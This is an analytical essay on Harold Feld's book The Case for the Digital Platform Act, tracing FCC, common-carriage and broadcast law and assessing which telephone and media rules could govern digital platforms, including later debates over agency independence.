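# Harold Feld on FCC history as a model for governing platforms and AI

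## Harold Feld and the communications law behind the argument

Harold Feld is an American communications lawyer and Senior Vice President of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy organisation that works on telecommunications, copyright and the internet. In *The Case for the Digital Platform Act* (2019) he proposes a federal law to regulate digital platforms such as Google, Facebook and Amazon. He models it on how the United States has regulated telephone companies and broadcasters since the early twentieth century. The central agency in that history is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which Congress created in 1934 to oversee communication by wire and radio.

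### Feld's career and the book

Feld has spent most of his career practising before the FCC. After Princeton and Boston University's law school, he clerked for the D.C. Court of Appeals, handled freedom-of-information and privacy matters at the Department of Energy, and worked at the law firm Covington & Burling. In 1999 he joined Media Access Project, a public interest law firm, and stayed almost ten years, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Harold Feld Bio* (2013). Public Knowledge then hired him as its lead attorney before the FCC and in the courts. Next TV's *Public Knowledge Names Harold Feld SVP* reported that he was its legal director when a reorganisation made him Senior Vice President. Public Knowledge's *Our Team* page still lists him with that title in 2026.

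He also writes a blog, *Tales of the Sausage Factory*, on media and telecom policy. Senator Dick Durbin praised it in 2007 for helping people understand how FCC decisions affect them, and Feld marked its twentieth year with a post on 31 December 2023. The articles on the Benton Institute's *Harold Feld* page give a fair idea of his daily work, which includes spectrum sharing, broadband subsidies, net neutrality, and discrimination in who gets fast internet service. Several of them urge the FCC to act, and Feld also writes the agency's history as an advocate who wants things from it.

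Public Knowledge and the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, jointly published the book in May 2019, with a foreword by former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler. Feld argues that an industry can become so important to the economy and daily life that general competition and consumer law no longer suffice, and that Congress then has to write rules for that industry and put an agency in charge of it. He holds that platforms have reached this point. Because they resemble telephone networks and broadcasters in both their economics and their power over public debate, he looks to telephone and broadcasting law for the rules.

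The book is about platforms, not AI. Wheeler's foreword mentions AI once, in a passage on how large stores of data give a company a head start in developing it.

Lawyers call this approach sector-specific regulation, meaning rules and a regulator for one industry. Antitrust law covers every industry and mostly works after the fact, through enforcement cases. In 2019 most of the debate over the big platforms was about antitrust, and Feld thinks people had narrowed the debate by wrongly assuming that only a monopoly or a public utility can properly have its own regulator. He points out that Congress began federal food and drug regulation in 1906, set up a radio commission in 1927, and created a securities commission after the crash of 1929, and that lack of competition was not the main complaint in any of these cases. These examples disprove the assumption, but they don't show whether the agencies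 did their jobs well.

Feld leaves open who should regulate. Public Knowledge said in its launch statement that the best next step was a law establishing a new federal agency. Feld is more cautious in the book. He calls a fresh start the cleanest solution "in many ways", but advises Congress to write the law first and then choose among a new agency, the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces general competition and consumer law.

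### Common carriage

The Communications Act of 1934 combines two bodies of law, and Feld draws on both. The older is common carriage, the duty of a transport or communications business to serve everyone on just and reasonable terms. Judges developed it long before any statute and applied it to inns, toll roads and hauliers, among others. As Feld reconstructs the old test, what mattered most was that the business offered its service to the public at large instead of bargaining with each customer, and that being denied that kind of service seriously harmed a person's livelihood or daily life. Monopoly was not part of the test, and Feld uses taxis as a modern example. A city may have hundreds of them, but a passenger already locked inside one can't easily dispute a sudden new fare.

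Feld relies on *Munn v. Illinois*, a Supreme Court case from the 1870s. Illinois had fixed the rates of grain elevators, the huge storage buildings that grain from the western states passed through on its way to the coast. The owners objected that the state was taking their property and that elevators were a new kind of business, unknown to the old law of carriers. The Court rejected both arguments, holding that an owner who puts property to a use in which the public has an interest must "submit to be controlled by the public for the common good". Feld finds the rejection of the second argument more valuable because it means that a new technology gets no exemption, even if its public character becomes clear only decades after the business began.

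*Munn* is good authority for Feld that novelty is no defence, but it gives weaker support for applying the same duties to a competitive industry. There were nine elevator firms, but they agreed on prices among themselves, and the Court called the result a "virtual monopoly".

Congress put common carriage into federal law with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which at first covered only railroads. The Act required "just and reasonable" rates and banned special rates for favoured customers. The University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act* traces the phrase "just and reasonable" to the common law. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to enforce these duties, and according to the Constitutional Law Reporter it was the first federal independent regulatory agency. Such agencies, including the FCC, are run by commissions of several members, whom the law shields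 to some degree from the president's control.

Feld points to the telegraph as the reason to extend a railroad rule to messages. Whoever controlled the wires could delay a message, favour one customer over another, or refuse service, and so could influence commerce and the news. He recounts that Western Union's owners used this power to help Rutherford B. Hayes become president after the 1876 election. By the start of the twentieth century, the telegraph companies were common carriers.

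### Broadcast licences and the public interest

Radio posed a different problem because two stations transmitting on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other. With the technology of the 1920s, only a few stations could operate in any one place, so the government had to choose who could broadcast. Lawyers call this justification for licensing the scarcity rationale. A licence gave its holder exclusive use of a scarce public resource, and in exchange the holder became a kind of trustee for the local community.

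Under the law Congress wrote, the regulator may grant or renew a licence only if that serves the "public interest, convenience and necessity". Over the years the FCC interpreted this phrase to require stations to cover local and national news, air a range of views and not favour particular candidates. A station that ignored these duties risked losing its licence at renewal. Renewals can still be challenged. In 2023 Feld's blog published a long guide to a challenge to the licence renewal of Fox 29, a Philadelphia television station.

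Carriers and broadcasters have nearly opposite obligations. A telephone company must connect every caller, whatever they say, while a broadcaster decides what to air and answers to the regulator for the overall result. Charges matter a great deal for telephone service but hardly at all for broadcasting, since listeners paid nothing. Platforms carry private messages as a telephone company carries calls, and rank public feeds much as a broadcaster chooses programs, so Feld needs both traditions.

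Critics have always complained that the public interest standard is too vague to bind anyone. Feld acknowledges in his introduction that conservatives and neoliberals hold this view. He replies that the data and cost-benefit analysis they prefer are tools, which cannot determine what a legislature should aim for. That is true, but it does not explain why the aim should be left so open, and Feld himself proposes that Congress spell out the statute's purposes at the start. In January 2026, FCC commissioner Gomez (2026) also raised the complaint in *Summary of Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, telling a House subcommittee that the agency had for months been invoking an "undefined and unchecked" concept of the public interest to police speech the administration disliked.

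### From railroad law to the FCC, 1910 to 1934

Congress moved to a single communications regulator in stages, starting with the telephone. In 1910 the Mann-Elkins Act extended the Interstate Commerce Act to telegraph, telephone and cable companies and put them under the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). Feld's book gives the year as 1910 in its chapter on agencies but as 1914 in its executive summary. The statute shows that 1910 is correct. The annotated text in Chest of Books' *The Interstate Commerce Act* dates the clause that makes these companies common carriers to 1910, and the official print at GovInfo (1910) dates the amending Act to 18 June of that year.

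Feld's date of 1911 for the Kingsbury Commitment also needs correcting, since the usual date is 1913. American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T) owned the long-distance lines and used them to crush rival local telephone companies, and the Justice Department brought an antitrust challenge. AT&T settled with the commitment, which let independent local companies connect to its long-distance network. Feld says the ICC took up the commitment when Congress extended the agency's powers to telephones, but Congress had done that in 1910, before the commitment existed.

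The slip doesn't hurt his argument, and the true order may even suit it better. The ICC had regulated telephones for about three years when antitrust lawyers, not the ICC, got rival companies access to the long-distance lines. Feld reports that advocates of a new agency later complained that the ICC cared about railroads and paid little attention to telecommunications. The true order fits that complaint, as well as his advice that antitrust enforcers should keep their powers over an industry even after it gets its own regulator.

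Radio law began separately. In 1912 radio mostly meant individuals sending messages to one another, and Congress worried about amateurs who interfered with official traffic or spread false reports. The Radio Act of 1912 required operators only to fill in a form, keep to designated frequencies and give way to emergency calls. Administering the Act was so close to clerical work that Congress gave the job to the Department of Commerce.

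Commercial broadcasting made that arrangement obsolete within fifteen years. The Radio Act of 1927 replaced registration with licensing under the public interest standard and created the Federal Radio Commission to issue the licenses. The commission had to spread stations fairly among the states and communities, and it gained authority over "chain broadcasting", as networks were then called. Congress acted only partly to curb interference. In 1940, the Supreme Court wrote that Congress had acted out of "widespread fear" that monopolists would come to dominate broadcasting.

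That left telephones under the ICC, a railroad regulator, and radio under its own commission, while the two technologies were converging. A White House committee recommended combining their regulation. President Franklin Roosevelt then asked Congress for a single communications agency, arguing that federal oversight of utilities should be divided into three fields: transportation, power and communications. The Communications Act of 1934 created the FCC to replace the Federal Radio Commission and take over telephone and telegraph regulation from the ICC. The new agency's task was to secure "rapid, efficient, Nation-wide, and world-wide wire and radio communication service" at reasonable charges.

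Feld finds four lasting aims in the Act: service for everyone, consumer protection, public safety, and competition. Broadcasting adds a fifth, the health of democratic debate. Feld admits that competition is a surprising aim, because the FCC went on to regulate the telephone network for decades as a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supposedly serve more cheaply than several. But he points out that some members of Congress hoped radio telephony would one day compete with AT&T, and that the Act forbade common control of wire and radio businesses where the effect might be to substantially lessen competition. This shows that Congress wanted competition, although it had much less success in getting it.

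One of the main practical lessons Feld draws in the book is that Congress "took four tries" to find the framework, with laws in 1910, 1912, 1927 and 1934. In 1910 telephones looked like railroads, and in 1912 radio seemed to call for a registry. Nobody could easily have seen then that the two belonged together. Congress should therefore expect to get platform regulation partly wrong at first, but start anyway and revise.

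Counting the four laws as four attempts at one thing is a little generous, because they look that way only in hindsight from 1934. In 1910 Congress was adding telephones to a railroad statute, not trying to design a communications regulator, and two years later it dealt with radio as a separate subject. The count also makes it easy to overlook the harm a first attempt can do by staying in force for a long time while an industry takes shape. The ICC oversaw telephones for twenty-four years, and by Feld's own account the effort in that period to keep local telephone service competitive came "too little, too late."

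### Capture and public choice

The usual objection to any plan of this kind is agency capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the firms it regulates instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, because the companies have a great deal at stake in each decision, hold most of the technical information, and employ lobbyists who know the staff, while the public rarely notices the agency's proceedings. Much of this worry comes from public choice theory, a broader school of economics that treats legislators and officials as people who pursue their own interests, such as votes, budgets and careers, much as buyers and sellers do. The economists Buchanan and Tollison, whom Feld cites, summed up the theory as "politics without romance".

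Feld accepts the core of both ideas. He agrees that agencies are run by people with mixed motives, and that badly designed regulation can serve the incumbents. But he rejects the claim that regulation always does, and says its opponents have turned a caution into a dogma. His remedy is better design, in which Congress gives the agency wide powers, leaves antitrust enforcers, consumer protection agencies and state regulators free to act when the agency will not, and builds in ways to correct mistakes.

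This is a sensible position, though Feld asserts it more than he argues for it. He gives capture about a page of his introduction and examines no captured agency there. He also treats two fears as one, though they need different remedies. One is that a captured agency will go easy on big firms or shield them from newcomers. The other is that an empire-building agency will regulate for the sake of regulating. He blames public choice theory for flaws in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, saying that the second fear misled Congress into making it too easy for large carriers to escape regulation. Even if he is right, that doesn't answer the first fear, which is more awkward for a plan to hand a new industry to an expert agency. The ICC's neglect of the telephone fits neither fear, because the agency was preoccupied with another industry.

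## Which telephone and broadcast rules Feld would carry over to platforms

Feld starts with the aims of communications law before turning to its rules. The opening section he drafts for the Digital Platform Act restates the five aims he finds in telephone and broadcast law, from service for everyone to healthy democratic debate. The competition clause goes furthest, since it would commit the law to "reduce existing unhealthy levels of concentration" as well as prevent new ones.

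Feld warns repeatedly against applying old rules mechanically. The live-video site Twitch differs from cable television in where its programmes come from, how it makes money and how viewers choose what to watch, even though watching a channel can look the same on both. Because platforms mix the work of carriers and broadcasters, a rule from either tradition can work badly when applied to them.

### What counts as a platform

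Feld defines a digital platform as an online service that brings together two or more groups, such as buyers and sellers. At least one side must be open to the public, and people on that side must be able to do more than consume, for instance by posting videos or selling goods. The service must also have strong network effects, meaning it becomes much more valuable to each user as others join.

Feld's definition of a platform requires network effects at least as strong as a telephone network's. A broadcaster's value grows in proportion to its audience, N. On a telephone network anyone can call anyone else, so value grows roughly with the number of possible pairs, or N squared. Where users can form groups of any size, the number of possible groups is about 2 to the power N. Going from ten users to twenty doubles the first figure, quadruples the second and multiplies the third by about a thousand.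 The third figure is hard to take literally as a measure of value, because almost none of the possible groups will ever form.

Under Feld's definition, YouTube and Amazon are platforms, but Netflix isn't, because it makes or licenses programmes and sells them to subscribers much as a cable channel does. The definition also excludes broadband providers and operating systems. The law would cover only the part of a business that fits the definition, so Amazon's supermarket chain, Whole Foods, would still be regulated as a supermarket. Small platforms count too, and consumer protection rules would apply to Reddit as well as Facebook. But most of the competition rules would apply only to dominant platforms, so Feld needs a way to identify them.

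### The cost of exclusion

The usual way to assess a firm's dominance, defining a market and then measuring the firm's share of it, works poorly for platforms. In 2018 Senator Lindsey Graham and Mark Zuckerberg argued over whether Facebook had competitors. Feld thinks both had a point, because many companies overlap with some part of Facebook but none combines all the parts. There is also no agreed threshold for how large a share makes a firm dominant. In 1995 the FCC declared AT&T non-dominant in long-distance calling with nearly 60% of the market, while a federal court accepted that the retailer Toys "R" Us had market power with about 20%.

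Feld proposes to ask how much a business or a person would lose by being shut out of a platform. Consider a hypothetical shop that sells $200,000 of goods a year, $120,000 of it through one online marketplace. If the marketplace expelled it, the shop could recover $30,000 of those sales elsewhere, so it would lose $90,000 a year, or 45% of its sales. Feld treats this cost of exclusion as a sign of market power because an owner facing such a loss will accept higher fees or worse terms. The standard antitrust test asks whether a firm could raise its prices slightly without losing too many customers. That test is of little use when a service is free, but a platform can still impose worse terms and see whether people leave.

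Feld also gives a formula, borrowed from the scholars Rahul Tongia and Ernest Wilson:

cost of exclusion = total value of the network ÷ (possible users − actual users)

Feld would presume a platform dominant once it has half its possible users, because Tongia and Wilson see a "phase shift" at that point. Suppose a service has 100 possible users and its value is the square of the number who have joined. Dividing that value by the number of outsiders gives the loss per outsider, which is 50 with 50 members, 320 with 80 and 810 with 90. The loss doesn't jump at the halfway point, but rises from about 47 with 49 members to about 53 with 51. Past half, it exceeds the value per member simply because there are fewer outsiders than members.

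The shop's 45% can't be compared with Feld's 50%, because the first is a share of the shop's sales and the second is a share of the people who could use a platform. The formula also leaves out how much business the shop could recover elsewhere, which mattered most to the shop. A regulator would probably do better to ask the plain question, which a seller's accounts can help answer. Feld leaves room for this by letting the agency decide case by case that a smaller platform is dominant, for example because it offers unique access to officials or reporters. He also accepts that a costly exclusion may be justified, just as a public utility can eventually cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

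### Four telephone and media rules, adapted

The first rule Feld would adapt is interconnection, which requires telephone companies to connect with each other's networks. Without it, a large company can refuse calls from a small one, whose customers then have good reason to leave. The counterpart for platforms would be open interfaces, which let outside software exchange messages or data with the service. Feld would let the agency order dominant platforms to open their interfaces, and would let it set the licence terms.

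Connecting platforms is harder than connecting telephone networks. A call is much the same whoever carries it, but platforms compete by offering features that others lack, and a compulsory common interface could discourage that. A security flaw in a shared interface would also expose every company using it. Feld thinks incumbents exaggerate both dangers. He worries more that a company will open its interface in name only, as cable operators did when they licensed an "open" standard on terms that made it nearly useless to competitors.

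Number portability lets customers keep their telephone number when they change companies, which removes one of the main nuisances of switching. Feld's equivalent for platforms is data portability, the right to move personal data, including the record of one's contacts, to another service. He warns that number portability was harder to introduce than it looks. Engineers had to rebuild the system for assigning numbers and routing calls, and at first a company could take ten days to transfer a number.

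Contacts raise a problem that telephone numbers don't, because a list of a user's friends is also information about those friends. Feld would require the services to notify the friends and let them delete their details, and he would bar the new service from marketing to them. He would also let the departing user make the old platform erase its copy. These safeguards are sensible, but the bigger problem is that the friends stay on the old platform. Feld counts losing touch with them as a drawback of switching, and only an open interface that carries messages between services would remove it. Portability by itself is likely to achieve much less for social networks than it did for telephones.

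The third rule Feld would carry over is less familiar and may be the most promising. A burglar-alarm company that uses telephone lines has to tell the telephone company who its customers are and how its system works. The telephone company could use that information to copy the service and take the customers. The FCC therefore barred telephone companies from using what competitors had to reveal for any purpose except providing the connection, and Congress put the rule into statute in 1996. The same rule would stop Amazon from studying the sales of independent sellers on its site to decide which products to make itself. When Feld wrote, the European Union was investigating whether Amazon did this. The rule limits only how data is used, so Amazon could still collect what it needs to process orders. Violations would be hard to detect, because an outsider can't see why Amazon launched a product.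 Feld relies on audits, certified reports and lawsuits with fixed minimum damages to enforce the rule.

Ownership caps come from broadcasting. In 1996 Congress barred any company from owning television stations that together reached more than 35% of the national population. The cap was meant to preserve many independent sources of news, so it could be stricter than antitrust law. Capping a platform's users makes little sense when the service is global and works better as more people join. Feld suggests capping the business side instead, for example at 30% of digital advertising. Regulators would then have to define the digital advertising market, the kind of task that the cost of exclusion was supposed to spare them. His presumption against dominant platforms buying companies in related markets is easier to apply. The platforms could still build new services themselves, because Feld wants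 big platforms to compete with each other.

Feld is wary of break-ups because of what he calls the "starfish problem": some starfish, when torn apart, grow into several new ones. Separating Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp might produce three companies, each dominant in its own line of business. Or one might take the others' business, since the network effects that created the original giant would remain. The break-up of AT&T in the 1980s worked for a time because there was a clear line between local and long-distance service and the court barred the new local companies from crossing it. After Congress lifted the restrictions in 1996, the local companies bought up the long-distance ones. Feld would first try making a platform sell its products separately or run a business line through an independent affiliate, and would break it up only as a last resort.

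### Why nondiscrimination stops short of common carriage

Common carriage fits only a small part of what platforms do. A caller who dials a florist doesn't want the telephone company to suggest another one, but someone who types "florist" into a search engine wants it to choose among thousands. A search engine that treated every page alike would be useless. Feld thinks common carriage may suit messaging. For search and recommendations, he proposes narrower bans, such as one on favouring the platform's own products. A complainant would have to prove the effect of the conduct but not the motive.

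Two rules in the Cable Act of 1992 suggest how similar rules might work for platforms. One stopped cable companies from withholding the channels they owned from competing distributors. It worked well enough for satellite television to become a serious competitor, although cable companies exploited a gap in the wording for more than fifteen years. The other barred cable companies from demanding part-ownership of an independent channel in return for carrying it, and from favouring their own channels. Feld judges that it failed almost completely, because a company could always find another reason to turn a channel down and new channels learned to offer a stake "voluntarily".

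The first rule was easier to enforce because a refusal to sell is obvious, and contracts with distributors elsewhere showed what fair terms looked like. Search ranking resembles the second, harder case, because a platform nearly always has a plausible reason for placing one seller below another.

Feld proposes "black-box testing", in which the agency or a neutral tester checks the algorithm's results for forbidden bias without giving the complainant access to the code. Once a complainant had shown reasonable evidence of discrimination, the platform would have to disprove or justify it. He admits that tests can go out of date and may miss bias that appears only in real use, so he would allow other evidence too. This process is better than what cable channels had in 1992, but someone must specify what an unbiased ranking would look like, and Feld leaves that to the standard-setters.

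### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

Congress combined several of these tools in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Act required local telephone monopolies to rent parts of their networks to competitors at regulated wholesale prices, a practice called unbundling. It also required every carrier to interconnect with the others. Congress removed barriers between lines of business as well, expecting cable and telephone companies to enter each other's markets.

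Feld credits the Act with strong competition in voice service, and blames the later decline in competition on premature deregulation. Michael Powell, who became FCC chairman in 2001, held that deregulation helps create competition and shouldn't have to wait for it. Over the next decade the FCC dropped unbundling duties and price controls on interconnection, and companies that depended on them lost ground. Two of the old local monopolies bought the largest national challengers, AT&T and WorldCom. Feld writes that by 2019 most Americans had a choice of at most two wired broadband providers. He also blames judges who were hostile to regulation, and points to European countries where unbundling worked better.

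Jamison (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the same history in *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30*, a collection from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He argues that the Act succeeded where it removed legal barriers, and that compulsory sharing brought years of litigation and slowed technical progress. Adam Thierer, another contributor, argues that the internet grew because Congress aimed most of the rules at older industries. The economist John Mayo adds that prices have fallen significantly and that companies have invested more than $2 trillion since 1996. Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC when the Act passed, defends the sharing and pricing rules as necessary for competition. He now wants an AI commission modelled partly on the FCC of the 1990s, a proposal Jamison opposes.

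Mayo's figures don't show which of them is right. They cover both the years of compulsory sharing and the years after it, and Mayo cautions that the internet and mobile phones arrived at the same time. Feld's European comparison is closer to a proper test because it sets different rules side by side, but the study he relies on dates from 2010.

Both camps agree that the sharing rules were complicated and that companies fought them for years. Jamison faults the rules, while Feld faults the companies and judges who weakened them. Either way, Congress should expect platforms to fight just as hard. Feld concludes that rules should be clear enough to work without constant rulings, and that injured companies should be able to sue when the agency won't act. By that standard, data portability and the ban on exploiting competitors' data look stronger than his nondiscrimination rule, which would need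 a ruling in almost every case.

### Whether broadcast duties can move

Duties about content are harder to apply to platforms, because the First Amendment protects publishers from government control. The Supreme Court has made an exception for broadcasters because frequencies are scarce. On that basis it upheld the FCC's rules for radio networks in *NBC v. United States* (1943) and the fairness doctrine, which required stations to air opposing views, in *Red Lion* (1969).

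In a podcast debate with the economist Thomas Hazlett (Technology Policy Institute, *The FCC's Public Interest Standard*, 2025), Feld answered critics who say that everything valuable is scarce. He argued that gold is scarce by nature, but the government decides how many stations there can be and could double the number by halving the width of each channel. Since the government lets a few people broadcast and keeps everyone else off the air, he said, it may attach conditions for the benefit of those it excludes.

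Hazlett called *Red Lion* a "terrible opinion" and preferred *Miami Herald* (1974), in which the Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that made newspapers give political candidates space to reply. He believes the First Amendment leaves private editors free to exclude whomever they like. He added that the government gains no right to supervise the *New York Times*'s articles just because people now read them on their phones, over the airwaves.

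Feld's argument works well for broadcasting. It holds even for Hazlett's newspaper example, since the mobile company, not the *Times*, holds the licence for those airwaves. But it doesn't apply to platforms, because Facebook holds no broadcast licence for its feed and the government doesn't limit the number of social networks. The parts of the case for broadcast duties that depend on licensing therefore don't carry over.

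Feld's second argument in the Technology Policy Institute debate was that the Court in *Red Lion* also mentioned the lasting market power of established stations. A dominant platform could have similar power, but so could a dominant newspaper, and in *Miami Herald* the Court considered the concentration of newspaper ownership and still rejected the right-of-reply law. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court drew on *Miami Herald* when it described the curated feeds of large platforms as protected expression, although it sent the cases back without a final ruling.

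In the book Feld accepts that the Court has confined *Red Lion* to broadcasting, and he relies more on the *Turner* cases of the 1990s, in which the Court let Congress require cable systems to carry local stations because the rule helped spread information from many sources and favoured no viewpoint. In a similar spirit, he would treat a platform's functions separately. He would leave private messages alone, as telephone law does, and allow more regulation of what a platform shows to everyone. He also suggests a "wobbly algorithm" that would recommend a wider range of material than a user's habits predict. Feld calls his proposals on speech "particularly tentative", and requiring a platform to change its recommendations would certainly be challenged under *Miami Herald*. Limits on ownership are safer to carry over from broadcasting, since they leave the choice of content to the platform.

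## What the FCC's record shows about expert agencies

An agency has to apply whatever rules Congress writes for platforms, and Feld doesn't claim that the FCC has always done this job well. In most of the failures his book describes, the FCC shielded an industry it already regulated from a newer one.

### How the FCC protected established industries

Feld writes that the FCC delayed television to protect radio broadcasters. It later designed its cable rules to keep cable operators from competing directly with television stations, and until 1993 it held back mobile service to avoid disrupting the wired telephone companies.

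In the Technology Policy Institute debate, Thomas Hazlett explained the thinking behind the cable rules. The FCC assumed that cable would only ever supplement broadcasting. It also feared that cable would draw money away from the stations, whose programmes the agency believed it could improve. Protecting the stations' profits therefore counted as serving the public interest. Hazlett estimates the resulting delay at fifteen years.

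The FCC's duty to secure affordable telephone service for everyone made it wary of competition. The agency let AT&T charge more in cities to keep rural rates low. Suppose a line costs $20 a month to provide in the city and $60 in the country, and everyone pays $30. Three city customers then cover the loss on one rural customer. If a rival offers the city customers a line for $25, they leave, and AT&T loses the money that subsidized rural service. A regulator responsible for rural service therefore has a good reason to keep that rival out.

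The Justice Department had no such duty. It repeatedly sued AT&T over its conduct in related markets such as telephone equipment, and finally over long-distance service. The FCC didn't seriously promote competition until the late 1960s and 1970s. Feld finds it hard to imagine the break-up of AT&T without an antitrust enforcer willing to act where the FCC would not.

Feld argues that an agency told to keep an industry healthy will keep doing so until something changes its direction. He describes something similar in banking, where regulators saw their mission as keeping the financial sector healthy, not protecting consumers. Congress eventually created a separate Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

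### What the FCC did with new instructions

Feld's best example of a change of direction is mobile service. In 1993 Congress amended the Communications Act to address it and authorised the FCC to auction licences. The wireless industry grew rapidly, and in 2019 Feld still considered it the most competitive part of communications, despite a significant rise in concentration. Mobile technology was also improving, so the growth alone doesn't show how much Congress's new instructions achieved.

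The FCC also had to learn how to run auctions, and it hired staff to build the software. Jamison's *Disbanding the Federal Communications Commission* credits the much older idea to the economists Ronald Coase and William Vickrey, who wrote about auctions in 1959 and 1961. In 1982 Congress had given the FCC another unfamiliar job, certifying computers and other devices that emit radio signals as a side effect. Both examples show that an old agency can learn new skills, but these were technical jobs connected with radio, much closer to the FCC's usual work than judging an online marketplace would be.

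Feld concludes that Congress must give explicit orders if it wants an agency to make room for newcomers. That is sound advice, but his own history suggests that other factors can also lead an agency to do so. The FCC turned towards telephone competition decades before the Telecommunications Act of 1996. In the Technology Policy Institute debate, Hazlett credited deregulation under President Carter, before the Cable Act of 1984, with finally letting cable compete.

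### The choice of agency

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already polices platforms under its general powers, and it has binding settlements with Google and Facebook. Its supporters say this gives it as much expertise as a specialised regulator would have. They also doubt that platforms form a distinct industry. If being a platform is just a way of doing business, the FTC needs only a specialist unit, much as a police force has a homicide division.

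Feld answers that the FTC usually acts after the event to preserve existing competition, whereas his law would need rules made in advance to increase competition. The FTC also lacks experience with online harassment, political disinformation and public safety. It could hire people who have that experience, but Congress would then be building a new agency inside the FTC.

The FCC has long experience writing rules in advance, and Congress has extended its powers to new technologies before. Feld worries that the agency would favour the cable and telephone companies it knows over the platforms. It might also neglect shopping sites, which have little in common with a telephone network, just as the Interstate Commerce Commission once neglected telephones.

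Feld's more serious objection to the FCC concerns speech. Congress has been careful to let the agency regulate the licensed stations that carry programmes, but not the people who produce them. He thinks the FCC's wide discretion is tolerable because it is tied to physical networks, and that putting platforms under the agency would weaken this protection for speech.

A new commission would have no old industry to protect and no other work to distract it. Feld regards the main objections as political, since opponents would complain about the expense and more bureaucracy. He plays down the danger of confusion between agencies, because the FTC already shares work with the Justice Department, the FCC and the Food and Drug Administration. A 2019 House of Lords report did not choose between a new agency and several existing ones, and proposed a committee to coordinate them.

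Feld is inconsistent about cost. He says it would be cheaper to create a new agency than to remake the FTC, but a few pages later he says that creating an agency invariably costs more than expanding an old one. He also leaves out a risk that follows from his account of the FCC. A commission that oversees only platforms could come to see the health of today's platforms as its purpose, whereas the FTC, despite its gaps, has no single industry to protect.

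### Safeguards against a protective regulator

To counter this tendency, Feld would have Congress state the agency's goals clearly and give it enough money to pursue them. He also wants the agency to have many tools and "reasonably broad discretion" over their use. Clear goals are compatible with broad discretion if Congress holds the agency to the goals but leaves it room to choose how to meet them. Vague goals would bring the tendency back.

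The history of cable shows why a regulator shouldn't stop treating a company as dominant too early. By law, a cable system faced "effective competition" once two comparable services covered half its area and 15% of households subscribed to a rival. Nearly every system met this test, yet prices rose far faster than inflation for almost two decades. Feld would therefore keep a company classified as dominant until it proved that its market had changed.

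Antitrust enforcers would keep their powers as well, which would take careful drafting. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court refused to let antitrust law add to sharing duties that the FCC was already enforcing, even though the 1996 Act had a clause preserving antitrust law. Feld's main text wrongly suggests that the FCC had released Verizon from those duties, but his footnote on the FTC economist Howard Shelanski gives a better account. Feld recommends that Congress say, for each rule, whether it displaces antitrust law, a remedy that suits either account.

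Feld would also protect states' antitrust and traditional consumer laws from preemption (being overridden by federal law). State rules written specifically for platforms would have less protection, because he accepts that local companies sometimes use state law to keep out newcomers. But the federal agency would have to justify each preemption separately, on a record that a court could review.

Private lawsuits are meant to help when an agency fails to act. In 2000 plaintiffs sued over the price of prisoners' phone calls. The judge referred the matter to the FCC in 2001, under a doctrine that lets an expert agency decide such questions first. The FCC didn't issue interim rules until 2013 or final rules until 2015. A court struck down the final rules in 2017, after a new chairman ordered the agency to stop defending its price caps. For platforms, Feld would abolish such referrals or set a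 deadline for them. He would also stop companies from forcing customers into arbitration or making them give up class actions.

Feld uses "due process" mainly to mean what platforms owe the businesses that depend on them. A marketplace would have to give sellers reasonable notice of significant changes. If it worked like a shopping mall, it would also have to explain why it expelled a seller and hear any appeal.

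Companies need protection from the regulator too. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's enforcement powers by eight votes to one in *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), as Earthjustice's *Supreme Court Affirms Federal Agencies’ Authority to Protect the Public* reports. But the FCC had to make concessions, which Blair Levin, former chief of staff to FCC chairman Reed Hundt, describes in the Technology Policy Institute's *The “Particular Dangers” of Slaughter’s Impact on the FCC*. The agency accepted that a company can ignore its penalty orders until the Justice Department takes the case to court, where the company has a right to a jury.

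That right helps a company accused of breaking a rule, but it does much less for one waiting for the FCC to approve a merger or renew a licence, because the agency can harm that company simply by delaying.

### Political control under Brendan Carr

By October 2025 Feld worried more about political control than industry capture. In the Technology Policy Institute debate, he said the FCC under its chairman, Brendan Carr, had hijacked the public interest standard. Carr spoke of localism, the idea that stations should serve their own communities, but Feld thought Carr was imposing a "national censorship standard" by threatening action over content the administration disliked.

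One of Feld's examples was Carr's delay of the merger between Skydance and Paramount, the owner of CBS. Feld said most people on his side believed the delay had led to the CBS host Stephen Colbert losing his job. His claim that Carr had obtained commitments to other changes at CBS was better supported. Feld admitted that nobody could tell whether Colbert's programme was really losing $40 million or more, as people had claimed.

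This is almost the reverse of capture because, by Feld's account, Carr used the companies' need for approval to get what the administration wanted. Feld blamed the FCC's loss of independence. He said the drafters of the first broadcasting law had feared both government propaganda and censorship by station owners, and chose an independent commission as a compromise.

The legal basis for that independence was weaker than the word suggests. Radio Ink's *SCOTUS* notes that the Communications Act has no clause limiting the president's power to dismiss FCC commissioners. Their protection rested on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Supreme Court let Congress shield FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause. In December 2025 Carr told the Senate that the FCC was "not formally an independent agency".

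### The end of *Humphrey's Executor*

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed two Democratic FTC commissioners without alleging any wrongdoing. The majority reasoned that the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court. Because the Constitution gives executive power to the president, the majority concluded that the president must be able to dismiss the people who use it.

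In *Gomez on SCOTUS Decision on Independent Federal Commissions* (2026), Gomez objected that Congress had made "a deliberate choice" to insulate the FCC from political pressure. But the FCC has the same kinds of power as the FTC. A platform commission on Feld's model would too, so the president could almost certainly remove its members at will.

On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of the Fed's distinct history. In the Technology Policy Institute essay, Levin suggests arguing that the FCC deserves similar treatment, since a president who controls it can pressure the media that cover him. Levin doesn't expect the argument to win.

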